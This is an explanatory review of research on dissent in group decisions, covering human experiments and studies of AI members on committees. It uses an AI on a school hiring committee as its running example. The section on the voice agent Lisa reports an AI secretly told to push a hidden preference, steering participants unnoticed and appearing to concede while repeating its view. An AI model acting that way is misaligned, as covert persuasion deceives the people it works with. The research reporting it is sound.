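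The benefit of wrong dissent is less certain than the benefit of having a member who is right. If one more of the 28 agreeing groups had chosen C, the difference between 7% and 26% would not have been statistically significant. Stasser and Titus looked for the same effect in 1985 and didn't find it. The groups they set up to disagree chose the best candidate 12% of the time, compared with 24% for the groups they set up to agree. But they tried to create disagreement by handing out conflicting facts, and this produced the intended preferences in at most 15 of 57 groups.

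Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2001), in *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, had groups of three choose among three candidates for a professorship. A single dissenter hardly helped, as only 5% of those groups found the best candidate, compared with none of the groups that agreed from the start. Half of the groups in which each member preferred a different candidate found the best one, but one member of each of those groups must have preferred that candidate from the start.

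These results give the AI a reason to state a ranking it holds with little confidence, but not to invent one. Ruth and Omar would count an invented ranking as evidence for A, and the AI may be able to bring out the same facts by asking them what else they know.

*The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, a meta-analysis of 78 articles, concludes that disagreement among top managers over fundamental questions of strategy is bad for their organisations. The students choosing a pilot in the laboratory shared a goal, knew there was a right answer and went home after about 100 minutes. Top managers have to work together for years and may disagree about the goal itself. Some of the association could also arise because managers of a failing company have more to disagree about. A committee filling one post is closer to the students' situation, though Ruth and Omar will still be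 colleagues afterwards.

### Assigned and authentic dissent

If disagreement can help even when it is mistaken, a group that agrees could appoint somebody to disagree. In 1587 the Catholic Church created the devil's advocate to argue against each candidate for sainthood. Nemeth doubted that this worked as well as real disagreement, and she describes two experiments on it in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

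In the first, people sat in fours at a table with partitions and communicated by computer about compensation for an injured person. All the participants favoured a low sum. The experimenters had written all the messages that participants received from the others. In some groups, one of these supposed members argued for a high sum as her own opinion. In others, she gave exactly the same arguments, but participants knew that the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts. Those who faced the authentic dissenter considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts in support of the view they already held.

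The second experiment, from *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether a more believable devil's advocate would do better. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and afterwards each participant proposed as many solutions as possible. In one version, nobody knew the advocate's own opinion. In another, everyone knew that she disagreed with what she was arguing, and in a third, everyone knew that she agreed with it. The three versions produced about the same results. People who faced an authentic dissenter came up with more solutions, and more creative ones, than people who faced any of the devil's advocates, including the one known to agree with her own argument.

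Nemeth explains her results by saying that people engage differently with someone playing a part, because they can't persuade that person to change position. *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, argues instead that devil's advocates do badly because they have little to gain from pressing their case and often don't try hard. That may be true in companies, but it can't explain Nemeth's results, because the dissenters' words were identical.

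The "authentic" dissenter in the second experiment was an accomplice typing from a script, so participants' beliefs about her, rather than her actual opinion, made the difference. Nemeth and her colleagues also counted thoughts and solutions, which does not show whether a group chose correctly.

In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups agreed at the start and others had one member who really disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how strongly each group sought information that supported the option it already favoured. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did.

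According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, likewise report that devil's advocacy improved group performance compared with expert advice without organised conflict. Most of this is compatible with Nemeth's findings, despite seeming to contradict them. Schwenk compared an assigned dissenter with no dissenter, whereas Nemeth compared an assigned dissenter with an authentic one, so an assigned dissenter could be better than none but worse than an authentic one.

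Nemeth thinks that devil's advocates lead people to convince themselves that they were right all along. If so, appointing one could leave a group worse off than having no dissent, but Schwenk's results count against that. Those results don't show that the disagreement itself helped. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that techniques like devil's advocacy also give the discussion a structure, which might be what helps. Better decisions may also be less popular. Middle managers who used devil's advocacy made better decisions than those who sought consensus, but they were less willing to accept what their group had decided.

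Real and assigned dissent can also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied groups that repeatedly decided how to divide money between two alternatives. Groups tended less to keep putting money into a losing alternative when their members disagreed at the start and they also used a devil's advocate. Perhaps the assigned role made it easier for the real dissenters to speak up, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

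### Holding a minority position

Serge Moscovici, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux carried out the classic experiment on persistence in 1969. They showed groups of six people 36 blue slides and asked everyone to name the colour aloud. Two of the six were the experimenters' accomplices. When these two called every slide green, the other four said "green" in 8.4% of their answers, and about a third of them did so at least once. When the two called 24 slides green and 12 blue, the figure was 1.3%. In groups without accomplices, it was 0.25%.

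More than nine answers in ten were still "blue", so the effect on what people said was small. The consistent pair also affected what people saw, or at least how they labelled it. In a later test taken alone, people who had sat with the pair called more of the colours between blue and green "green". This included people who had never said "green" in front of the group.

The slides were all blue, so consistency made a false claim more persuasive. A member who never wavers may be as persuasive when it is wrong as when it is right, and the others can't use its consistency to tell which it is.

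A minority can also be consistent without repeating itself. In 1974 Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki ran a version in which people could name more than one colour. A minority that said "green" or "green-blue" depending on the slide's brightness, a rule the others could see, had more influence than one that always said "green".

Gabriel Mugny, a social psychologist in Geneva, distinguished holding a position from refusing to negotiate. In his experiments, people read statements from a minority that blamed industry for pollution. In the rigid version, the minority demanded harsh measures such as closing polluting factories, while in the flexible version it would settle for fines. It blamed industry equally firmly in both. The flexible minority usually changed readers' stated opinions more, and Mugny thought this was because readers could dismiss the rigid one as dogmatic.

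The hiring AI could likewise grant that B gave the better trial lesson but maintain that two years of rising exam results favour A. It should keep arguing this only while the results are credible, and they no longer are after Omar's call to A's previous school.

### Earning the right to disagree

Moscovici's minorities disagreed from the first slide, but the psychologist Edwin Hollander thought that members usually have to earn the right to disagree. In *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit* (1958), he proposed that members build up credit with a group by being good at its task and meeting its expectations. This credit lets them behave differently, but doing so uses it up, and a member who runs out loses influence or a place in the group.

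Hollander tested part of this in 1960 with groups of engineering students, each with one accomplice. The accomplice gave the right answer in 11 of 15 rounds. In some groups he also broke the group's rules of procedure, for example by speaking out of turn, and he started earlier in some of these groups than in others. As his record became clear over the rounds, the students accepted more of his suggestions. He had more influence if he kept the rules at first and broke them later than if he broke them from the start.

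Both pieces of advice are hard to follow at once, because a member who conforms to earn credit is not dissenting consistently. They fit together better if the member conforms on procedure but not on substance. An AI that keeps to its three minutes, answers Ruth's questions and reports its real ranking meets the committee's expectations without giving up any judgement. If it agreed with Ruth and Omar on early appointments only to earn their trust, it would mislead them about those appointments, and they could learn nothing from its record about how well it judges.

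### Training people to speak up

Airlines and hospitals train junior staff to challenge a senior colleague who seems to be making a dangerous mistake. Under aviation's two-challenge rule, a pilot who twice questions a colleague's action and gets no adequate answer assumes the colleague is incapacitated and takes control. Hospitals teach a version in which staff voice a concern at least twice and, if that doesn't resolve it, take stronger action or go to someone more senior.

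Graded assertiveness sets out the steps in between. One common scheme has four, called probe, alert, challenge and emergency. A nurse who sees a doctor about to give the wrong drug might first ask whether he meant to use it, then say that the patient is allergic to it, then ask him to stop until they have checked the chart, and finally step in. Early on, the doctor can correct himself without embarrassment. If he has a good reason that the nurse doesn't know about, he can explain it in answer to the first question.

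Trials of this training have had mixed results. In *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule* (Pian-Smith and colleagues, 2009), 40 trainee anaesthetists went through simulated cases in which senior colleagues gave doubtful orders. After a debriefing that taught the rule, the trainees challenged doctors more often and more effectively in a second case, but did not improve at challenging nurses. The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice or from knowing what to look for.

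Raemer and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, ran a randomised trial with 71 practising anaesthetists. In a simulated operation, those who had taken a short workshop spoke up no more than those who had not. The two trials differed in too many ways to show why only one found an effect. Both measured what people said in a simulation, and neither could show whether patients were safer.

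### Which findings apply to an AI

The training just described is meant to overcome fear, but an AI member has no career that Ruth could damage. It needs a two-challenge rule for a different reason, which is that it can restate its case indefinitely without embarrassment. Two challenges are the minimum for a nurse, but they could be the maximum for an AI. It would raise the exam results, raise them once more if nobody had answered the point, and then accept the majority's choice with its disagreement recorded in the minutes. It should not take control as the pilot does, because that step is for emergencies and the pilot is qualified to fly the plane.

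The same lack of risk may make an AI less persuasive. Nemeth attributes some of a dissenter's effect to visible courage, which an AI doesn't show when it objects. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, an AI presented a junior member's private objections as its own. This led the juniors to participate more, but they felt less safe, so adding a member who risks nothing doesn't automatically protect those who do face risks.

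People may also doubt that an AI means what it says. Nemeth's experiments suggest that what matters is whether the group believes the dissenter is sincere, rather than whether the dissenter actually is. If Ruth thinks the AI objects to everything by design, she may treat it like a devil's advocate and defend B harder. The AI's written ranking from the silent step would show her that it preferred A before it knew anyone else's view. The AI could also tell her what would change its ranking, which answers Nemeth's point that nobody can persuade a person who is playing a part. These guesses are reasonable, but Nemeth's results cannot confirm them because her participants believed they were dealing with a person.

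Standing in the group is harder for an AI to earn. Hollander's accomplice gained influence by repeatedly being right in front of the group, but a school may not learn for years whether it hired the right teacher. An 80% success rate elsewhere is a reason to listen to the AI, but Ruth and Omar haven't seen those successes themselves. Moscovici's minority also had two members who appeared to agree independently. A second copy of the same AI would not provide independent agreement, because the two copies would probably make the same mistakes.

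In the hidden profile experiment, groups did better because they talked more about the best candidate. Of the findings here, this one depends least on who the dissenter is. A fact about A's classes is as useful from an AI as from Omar, provided that the others take it up. Researchers can't safely find out whether people would do so by having language models play them. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) gave each model the starting answer of a real participant in an online discussion of a logic puzzle. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% or 96% of the simulated ones, depending on the model's mode. On a reworded version of the puzzle, groups in one mode agreed almost every time, and 74% of all groups in that mode agreed on a wrong answer.

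## Close observation of groups with an AI member

Nemeth's participants believed that the dissenter was a person. To learn how people treat an AI that disagrees with them, researchers have to observe groups that include one. In a 2023 study, Zheng and colleagues, whose timings the hiring committee borrows, observed ten small committees in which an AI had an equal vote. The AI was much less fluent than a current language model, but the researchers had to write down exactly when it would ask a question, admit doubt or give way, so readers can see what each rule did.

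### Two teachers and an AI

Each committee, made up of an AI called AESER and two English teachers, met by video call to rank three stories about patience by American seventh-grade pupils. Eighteen of the twenty teachers worked in Chinese middle schools and two at a university. Zheng and colleagues chose stories that earlier human graders had scored similarly, so that the ranking would not be obvious. They also made sure that the AI's scores for the three stories differed from one another, so that it would have a ranking to defend.

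Those scores came from a neural network trained on essays marked by people. It gave each essay an overall score and separate scores for content, organisation, style and conventions. On essays outside its training data, the agreement between its overall scores and the human graders' was 0.815, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. To justify a score, the AI quoted the sentences that had raised or lowered it most.

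The network could not hold a conversation, so a researcher handled that part. In a wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person operates part of a system that participants believe is automatic. The "wizard" in this study joined the call as an apparent observer, with his camera off and microphone muted. When a teacher asked the AI something, he picked the type of question and the essay it concerned. Software then filled in a template with the network's scores and sentences, and a synthetic voice read out the result. If no template fitted, the AI could only say that it didn't know. The wizard was not allowed to invent arguments, which kept the AI close to what the technology of the time could do. The researchers told the teachers about him after each session.

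### How it asked, hedged and gave way

After the sharing round, the software compared the AI's scores with each teacher's. When the AI and a teacher ranked two essays in opposite orders, the software generated a question for that teacher. For example, if a teacher rated Essay A above Essay B for style and the AI rated B above A, the teacher might have to explain why. The wizard waited for about five seconds of silence, then chose a question on something the group had not yet discussed. In early trials he had made up the questions himself, but this was hard work and risked making the AI inconsistent.

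Asking questions where the scores conflict makes sense, because the answers may affect the ranking. But the AI had no way to turn a teacher's answer into a new score, so its questions could help only the human members. The method also produces no questions when everyone agrees, so the AI would have nothing to ask in the hiring committee's hidden profile.

The AI's way of expressing doubt also came out of the early trials, in which people had found the AI "very aggressive" and said its conclusions sounded like a "reference answer". Zheng and colleagues therefore trained five versions of the network from different random starting points and used the spread of their scores to give each essay a confidence interval. If the intervals of two essays overlapped, the AI told the teachers it was unsure which was better.

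This kind of doubt covers only some of the ways the AI could be wrong. All five versions learned from the same essays, so they could all make the same mistake and still agree. One teacher said that some Chinese students with weak English memorise a few advanced sentences and put them into every essay, and she wondered whether the AI would give them higher marks for it. If none of the training essays had used this trick, all five versions might score such essays too highly, and the AI would appear certain.

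The AI could also change its ranking, but only if it was unsure about two essays and the teachers disagreed with it. At the end of the discussion, it then asked the teachers whether it should swap the two essays, and it changed its final vote if both teachers said yes. Zheng and colleagues chose this simple rule because few methods existed for combining an AI's judgement with the opinions of several people.

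Under this rule, no argument could change the AI's ranking when it was confident, but when it was unsure it would change its ranking without hearing a reason. On the hiring committee, the AI would ignore Omar's telephone call if it was confident and could give in to Ruth's appeal for unanimity if it was unsure. An unsure member may still be right to follow two experienced teachers, but the rule did not distinguish between times when they were relying on their experience and times when they only wanted to finish.

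### Nine groups out of ten

Nine of the ten committees ended with the ranking that the AI had announced at the start. Eleven teachers had written down a different ranking before the discussion, and seven of them adopted the AI's. The AI may have had less influence than these results suggest, since the counts that Zheng and colleagues give imply the following starting positions.

| Before the discussion | Groups | Outcome |
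|---|---|---|
| Both teachers had the AI's ranking | 1 | The AI's ranking won |
| One teacher had the AI's ranking | 7 | The AI's ranking won in all seven; five of the other teachers adopted it and two moved closer to it |
| Neither teacher had the AI's ranking | 2 | In one group both teachers adopted it; in the other the AI changed its ranking at their suggestion |

In eight groups, the AI's ranking had two of the three votes before anybody spoke, so it would have won if everyone had voted for the ranking they started with. The discussion added one more win. In the seven split groups, the AI's vote mattered more than anything it said, because the two teachers alone would have been deadlocked.

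The seven teachers who changed their minds may have heard good arguments, but not necessarily from the AI. Several of the dissenting teachers said that the other teacher had convinced them. One recalled that his colleague had shown how closely an essay kept to its topic, a point he thought the AI had missed. In that case, the group adopted the AI's ranking for reasons the AI had not given.

The teachers may also have conformed. One said she still disagreed after her colleague had spoken, and began to doubt herself only when she saw that the AI's ranking exactly matched her colleague's. In the seven split groups, the teachers who had disagreed with the AI rated it as more "powerful" than their partners did (3.6 against 2.4 on a seven-point scale). The AI had introduced itself as trained on about a thousand student essays, and half of all the teachers said this made it more credible. Zheng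 and colleagues suggest that the data may have seemed like a crowd of hidden graders behind the AI.

The teacher's self-doubt was not necessarily a mistake, because the AI and her colleague had reached their rankings separately. Someone could have changed sides at that moment out of either good judgment or conformity.

Or the AI's ranking may have been a good one. Nine of the twenty teachers arrived at it on their own. Three essays can go in six orders, so random guessing would have produced only three or four matches. If most teachers tend towards that ranking once they have studied the essays, some of those who first ranked them differently might have switched to it after 15 minutes with a colleague and no AI.

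The study cannot separate these explanations because every committee had an AI, and the AI always started from its real ranking. Zheng and colleagues had no agreed right answer and did not set out to measure how well the teachers scored. To find out what the AI contributed, researchers would need some pairs without an AI and others in which it defended a different order of the same essays, and they would need to vary whether it gave reasons. Controlled experiments on how far people yield to an AI can make such comparisons.

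The interviews don't settle the question either. Nine teachers described themselves as confident and not easily swayed by the AI, but people are often poor judges of what influenced them. The two researchers who analysed the transcripts had also run the sessions, one as coordinator and the other as the wizard, so they knew first-hand what the AI had done in each discussion.

### Good questions from a rigid member

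Twelve of the twenty teachers said they valued the AI's questions. One, with more than 20 years of experience, called them challenging and re-read an essay. Another said that teachers don't think as clearly while scoring, and that a question gave her a chance to organize her reasons. In four groups, the AI helped people notice details they had overlooked, such as the variety of an essay's sentence structures. Such questions and details can help a group even if the AI's ranking is wrong, but nobody checked whether they improved the committees' rankings.

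When two teachers could not agree, some asked the AI to judge between them, and one asked what it thought of both their views. No template covered these requests. Others asked about the essay itself. One pair disagreed about whether Essay B was off-topic, and when neither could convince the other, one asked the AI whether the essay covered a good topic.

Six teachers also offered their own interpretations of what the AI had said. In one group, the AI had criticised the opening sentence of Essay C, and one teacher could not see why. Her colleague suggested that the AI thought the sentence defined patience poorly. But the network had only calculated how much the sentence lowered the score, so the colleague had credited the AI with her own reasoning. When people do this, an AI's judgement can look better founded than it is, and the group may count one person's argument twice.

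Several teachers found it easier to argue with the AI than with certain colleagues. They recalled earlier meetings in which people defended their own students or kept quiet in front of senior staff, and one guessed that senior teachers' statements carried more than 90% of the weight. They said discussions with the AI stayed on the essays. These comparisons rely on memory. The two teachers in a pair usually had similar experience, so the study did not test whether an AI helps a junior teacher stand up to a senior one.

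The complaints were mostly about what happened after the first round. In most groups the two teachers talked mainly to each other, and they felt less heard by the AI than by their human colleague. The AI's questions could seem unrelated to the discussion. One teacher supposed that it had caught the word "organisation" and asked about it without following the argument. Even when the AI offered to change its ranking, one teacher thought that it wanted help with its own uncertainty and had no interest in his opinion.

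All but one of the teachers thought the AI was worth having, but eleven would have preferred it to work like an assistant. They disagreed about whether it should keep its vote.

Much of this rigidity came from the templates. A current language model can answer unforeseen questions and refer back to what Omar said five minutes ago. But it can also reply "good point" and continue exactly as before, which is harder to notice than a repeated template.

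### An agent that can follow the conversation

Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, studied an AI that ran without a hidden human operator. They built a voice agent called Lisa on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and had it join video calls with 18 pairs of people who already knew each other. Each pair played consultants to a school and held three discussions, about a set of signature pizzas, a course on global citizenship and the layout of a school on Mars.

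Each participant started with an assigned preference. One person in each pair held theirs strongly, and the other was flexible. Lisa, the AI, also had a preference and was told to promote it gently, but the participants did not know this. The hidden preference let the researchers follow how an AI's view enters a discussion. An AI on a hiring committee should announce its ranking rather than hide it as Lisa did.

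Each pair tried three layouts. In the first, Lisa sat at a virtual table with them and could speak whenever the conversation paused for three seconds or more. In the second, it waited at the edge of the screen and could raise a hand but not speak until someone invited it in. In the third, it was not in the main call, but each person could visit it in a private room.

In discussion, Lisa supplied many of the new ideas and the people built on them. They also treated it much like a colleague, letting it speak when the conversation slowed and asking it to check conclusions they already agreed on. Each invitation gave it another chance to promote its preference. When people objected to what it said, the person with the stronger preference usually objected first, and the other then began to question Lisa too.

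Some participants said they had been more polite to the AI than they wanted to be because their partner was watching. Deutsch and Gerard would call this normative influence, though it came from the other person in the call rather than the AI. For example, Ruth may let the AI finish a weak argument because she doesn't want her partner, Omar, to think she's rude.

In the layout at the edge, people had a button for sending Lisa away but seldom used it. Most pairs noticed Lisa's raised hand, grew curious and invited it in earlier than they had meant to, then left it there. Removing it could mean negotiating with a partner who wanted it to stay, and one participant who did remove it had to explain why.

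When Lisa was invited to join, some people argued with it at length even after they had agreed with each other. In the Mars discussion, one pair put science labs first and gyms second, reasoning that survival comes before everything else. Lisa replied that this "makes total sense" but then repeated its original preference for cultural and creative spaces, calling them the key to long-term purpose. Its polite wording could be mistaken for a concession. The silent ranking helps a committee catch this, because members can ask the AI for its current ranking and compare it with the silent one.

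In the private rooms, people rarely argued with Lisa. If they disliked an answer, they left, and they brought back only what seemed to support their own ideas. One participant, planning the citizenship course, asked Lisa about a Japanese tea ceremony and returned with the suggestion of linking it to trade routes. The partner took up trade as well, and it shaped the rest of their discussion. Lisa's hidden aim had been a course that presented humanity as one interconnected system.

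Privacy made some pairs more competitive. In one pair, each person separately asked Lisa to help defeat the other's argument. Other participants presented Lisa as on their side even when it might not have been. If Ruth and Omar each consulted an AI alone, it could support both of them without either knowing.

Lisa also tended to agree with whoever had the stronger preference, because that person's views took up more of the conversation. One participant noticed this, worried that the other would feel outnumbered, and began to speak up for the other's ideas. This was kind, but on a hiring committee it would distort the discussion further. An AI that agrees with whoever talks most gives the group no new evidence, and a member who softens a sincere view to compensate withholds some of the evidence they have.

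When Johnson and colleagues asked participants to rate how much Lisa had influenced the final decision, the ratings did not differ significantly across the three layouts. But the ratings can't capture influence that people didn't notice, and the researchers saw such influence in the private rooms. People with strong preferences did report watching for errors more when Lisa was at the edge than when they met with it alone. None of the discussions had a right answer, so the study can't show whether Lisa made the results better or worse. Each change of layout also altered both how present the agent was and how much control people had over it.

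An agent that can speak at any time may speak too much. In another 2026 experiment, 16 teams discussed a moral dilemma with an AI teammate and 17 without one. The AI talked the most but added the least new information. A moral dilemma may offer few new facts for anyone to add, so the gap could be smaller on a hiring committee, where each member has read different material.

Lisa's rules show how this can happen. Before Lisa raised its hand, a second model usually checked whether its remark was relevant to the last ten turns of the conversation, but if Lisa had not spoken for two minutes, it raised its hand without the check. Zheng and colleagues' AI had the opposite fault, because it waited for five seconds of silence, which two lively teachers might never leave. It would be better for an AI to speak when it has a fact, a reason or a question that nobody has raised, however long it has been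 quiet.

### Feedback that people explained away

Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Observe, Ask, Intervene*, tested an AI facilitator, a "virtual co-host" that objected to how some people behaved but, unlike the AIs described so far, had no opinion on what the group should decide. The 68 participants met in 12 groups, seven of them with the co-host, to rank 15 items by their importance for surviving on a lifeboat.

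It was a simple program that recorded how long each person spoke. Partway through the meeting, it privately messaged those who had spoken less than average to ask whether they had felt able to express themselves and whether anyone's behaviour had held them back. Depending on the answers, it then privately advised the host on how to include people, with a chart of speaking times, or told the most talkative member to leave more room for others.

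Almost everyone interviewed liked that the co-host asked first. Some worried that a system that judged only by appearances might step in on behalf of someone who was content. Of the 17 quieter members who received the co-host's questions, ten disagreed that it was distracting and four agreed.

The advice itself did not work, because hosts and talkative members found reasons why it did not apply to them. Houtti and colleagues conclude that AI agents put little normative pressure on people, which makes their criticism easier to take but also easier to dismiss. The co-design study *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* points to a similar trade-off, where an AI's detachment makes it seem neutral but leaves it without the authority to shape a team's decision.

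Some of those who dismissed the advice may have been right. The program always flagged the person who had spoken most as talking too much, even in a well-balanced meeting. Its advice appeared only twice in the first five groups, once because somebody had typed a wrong answer. To get more reactions, the researchers triggered it themselves in two more groups, regardless of what the quieter members had replied. A host who thought the meeting was going well and ignored the message may therefore have been rejecting either good advice or a false alarm.

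Participants rated their meetings more highly when the co-host was there, even though its advice had failed. They may simply have liked being asked, and one quiet member said the questions confirmed a frustration she already felt. With so few groups, the difference could also have come from the people in them.

The co-host's weakness is hard to reconcile with the teacher who doubted herself when an AI disagreed with her. Among other differences, the teacher's human colleague had sided with the AI, while the co-host criticised people in private and nobody else in the meeting knew. An AI may put little pressure on people by itself but much more when it turns a one-to-one disagreement into two against one. Neither study was designed to test this.

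### Speaking up after consulting a machine

When an AI cannot speak, people sometimes have to relay its information to the group. In *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) watched teams of four, drawn from 180 doctors and nurses in a Swiss hospital, treat a mannequin for a simulated heart attack, septic shock or multiple injuries with a collapsed lung. The AI was a ventilator that adjusted itself to the patient's breathing. The team could look up information on its screen, but the ventilator gave no opinion on the diagnosis and raised no objections, so it was not a group member in the sense used here.

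The researchers recorded each time someone consulted the ventilator or asked a colleague for information, and each time someone voiced a doubt or contradicted another person. In one example, a team member rejects a colleague's diagnosis, citing the breathing pattern on the ventilator and the faint sounds from the patient's right lung. Two specialists separately scored how well each team diagnosed and treated the patient.

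The analysis examined how often one type of event directly followed another. Each sequence received a z-value, which shows how far its frequency departs from chance. A value above 1.96 means the sequence occurred significantly more often than expected, and a value below −1.96 means it occurred significantly less often.

| What directly followed | Better-performing teams | Other teams |
|---|---|---|
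| A doubt, after consulting the ventilator | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| A doubt, after asking a colleague | −2.06 | −1.92 |
| A new hypothesis, after consulting the ventilator | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| A new hypothesis, after asking a colleague | −2.68 | −3.03 |

Members of the better teams, more than those of the others, tended to voice doubts straight after somebody had looked at the ventilator. They did not voice significantly more doubts overall (about six in 20 minutes, compared with about five). Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to contradict a colleague with a machine's information than with their own opinion, because they risk less embarrassment. A nurse, for example, can point to a number on a screen without claiming to know better than the doctor.

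The results fit that explanation without proving it. More skilled clinicians may get more out of the ventilator's data and also treat patients better, without the machine making anyone bolder. The negative values for colleagues may arise because a person who asks a colleague one question often asks another straight away, which makes the next recorded event less likely to be a doubt. The researchers did not assign some teams to use the ventilator's information and others to do without it, and they point out that their design cannot establish causes.

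If the effect is real, an AI can encourage dissent by giving people evidence to cite, even if it never argues. The exam results could give Omar that evidence. He might hesitate to tell Ruth that she has misjudged a candidate, but he can easily ask her to look at page four of the file.

Bienefeld and colleagues warn that people who get used to hiding behind the technology may stop voicing doubts that are just as sound but rest only on their own judgement. For example, Omar might have felt during B's trial lesson that the pupils were afraid of her, but he could not point to a page in the file to support that.

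## Experiments in which the AI argues against the group

The ventilator in the Swiss simulations gave doctors and nurses information to cite, but it never objected. Other researchers have built AIs to object and compared how groups decide with and without them.

### A devil's advocate against a biased model

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model much weaker than current ones. Groups of three strangers met in an online chat and predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. They saw eight facts about each defendant, such as age, race, earlier crimes and the latest charge. Each participant made a prediction alone, saw the prediction of a statistical model called RiskComp, discussed the case with the others and then predicted again. The majority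 of these final predictions became the group's decision, and everyone earned a small bonus if it was correct.

Chiang and colleagues deliberately biased RiskComp by removing from its training data every Black defendant with fewer than ten earlier adult crimes, a threshold that about 90% of all defendants fall below. The model was then right on 66% of test cases overall but on only 48% of cases from the excluded group. On the cases chosen for the experiment, it was right 37.5% of the time for the excluded group and 62.5% of the time for everyone else. Each group of participants judged eight cases, two of them from the excluded group, so RiskComp got four and a half right on average. In the practice round it had got six out of eight right, because none of those defendants came from the excluded group. Participants therefore had reason to trust it too much.

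In most groups, GPT-3.5 joined the chat as an openly labelled devil's advocate, with a red skull as its picture. It argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the prediction most of the group had made at the start, depending on the version. In the static versions, it posted only three short critical questions. In the interactive versions, it checked every message and challenged the writer's reasoning if the writer was analysing the case and agreed with the prediction it had to oppose.

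350 people in 120 groups finished, and some groups were pairs because a member had dropped out. The table compares each version with groups that had RiskComp but no devil's advocate. The p value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the devil's advocate had no effect.

| Devil's advocate | Groups | Difference from groups without one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | |
| Opening questions against RiskComp | 28 | Followed RiskComp somewhat more often when it was right (p = 0.062) |
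| Challenges to RiskComp throughout | 28 | More accurate decisions (p = 0.047) |
| Opening questions against the majority | 23 | None that was significant |
| Challenges to the majority throughout | 17 | None that was significant |

The gain in accuracy was small. Chiang and colleagues report it as 0.135 of a standard deviation. For decisions that are either right or wrong, that is at most about seven percentage points, or half an extra correct decision per group over the eight cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to twice the reported gain. Because the study compared four versions with the same control groups, a standard correction would also require a p-value below 0.0125, so the result needs to be replicated.

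A critic of a biased model should above all reduce over-reliance, which means following the model when it is wrong. None of the four versions did so significantly, though groups with an interactive critic over-relied somewhat less than groups with a static one (p = 0.063). Unexpectedly, the static critic of RiskComp seems to have reduced under-reliance, which means rejecting the model when it is right, mostly for defendants from the missing group, though this may be chance (p = 0.062). If the effect is real, perhaps people who found that they could answer three weak objections trusted the prediction more, which would fit Nemeth's view that devil's advocates strengthen the opinions they attack.

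The more accurate groups made most of their gain on the kinds of defendants in RiskComp's training data, so the critic did not fix the model's weakness on the kinds that were missing. It could hardly have done so, because the critic, GPT-3.5, was given RiskComp's predictions but not told which defendants the training data lacked. Chiang and colleagues suggest giving a critic that information in future.

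### Why the target mattered

Chiang and colleagues suggest two reasons why challenging the majority achieved so little. GPT-3.5 may not have been creative enough to argue convincingly for an unpopular view, or its challenges may have hurt the group's mood and people's confidence, so they talked less. Discussions were indeed shorter when the interactive critic opposed the majority than when it opposed RiskComp.

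Another possible reason is the set-up. There were only two possible predictions, so the two kinds of critic argued for different answers only when the majority started out disagreeing with RiskComp. In those cases the critic of RiskComp was on the majority's side and had little to say, because it replied only to people who agreed with RiskComp. The critic of the majority had to argue for RiskComp's answer to people who had just rejected it. That helps only if RiskComp was right more often than the majority in such cases, and its predictions were not very good.

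Challenging a majority may sometimes work. When Chiang and colleagues compared the two targets directly, the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.064), and only 17 groups had the interactive critic that challenged the majority.

The critic of RiskComp argued for the wrong answer in most cases, because it opposed a model that was right slightly more than half the time, so it can't have helped by being right. But it changed the discussion. People in groups with the interactive critic wrote about 200 more words than people in groups without a critic. The interactive critics asked participants to state their assumptions and sometimes invited a quiet member to speak, though nobody had programmed them to do the latter. In one group, the critic corrected somebody who had taken a 21-year-old for a juvenile. This resembles the hidden profile experiment, in which wrong dissent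 also helped groups by getting more facts discussed.

The interactive critics also wasted people's time by repeating arguments, raising facts that the profiles did not contain, and answering so slowly that the conversation had often moved on. A current model would probably do better on all three, but it might still irritate people who think the case is clear. When a critic asked one group to look beyond a defendant's record, a participant replied that the man had 19 prior crimes and there was "no time to rethink".

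### Better decisions and lower ratings

The groups with the interactive critic of RiskComp were the most accurate but rated their own work the lowest. On a five-point scale, they rated their success at 4.11, compared with 4.42 in groups that got only opening questions about RiskComp. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.82, compared with 4.41 in groups with no critic. Participants still rated the interactive critics as better and more collaborative than the static ones.

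Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument caused discomfort or discord, even though it improved the decisions. The critic may also have made teammates look worse by criticizing what they said throughout the discussion. Some of the lost confidence may have been justified. Eight facts about a stranger are a poor basis for predicting a crime, and a group that has gone through them carefully has more reason to notice this than one that agreed quickly.

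If a school chose its AI by asking committee members how well the meeting went, it could therefore reject the version that helped most. But the participants were anonymous and never met again, whereas Ruth and Omar could still think less of each other next term.

### Three seniors and a junior

Chiang's participants had equal standing. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Soohwan Lee and colleagues studied groups in which one member had something to lose by disagreeing. They randomly assigned 96 Korean participants to 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors would decide whether the junior received a bonus, though in the end everyone was paid the same.

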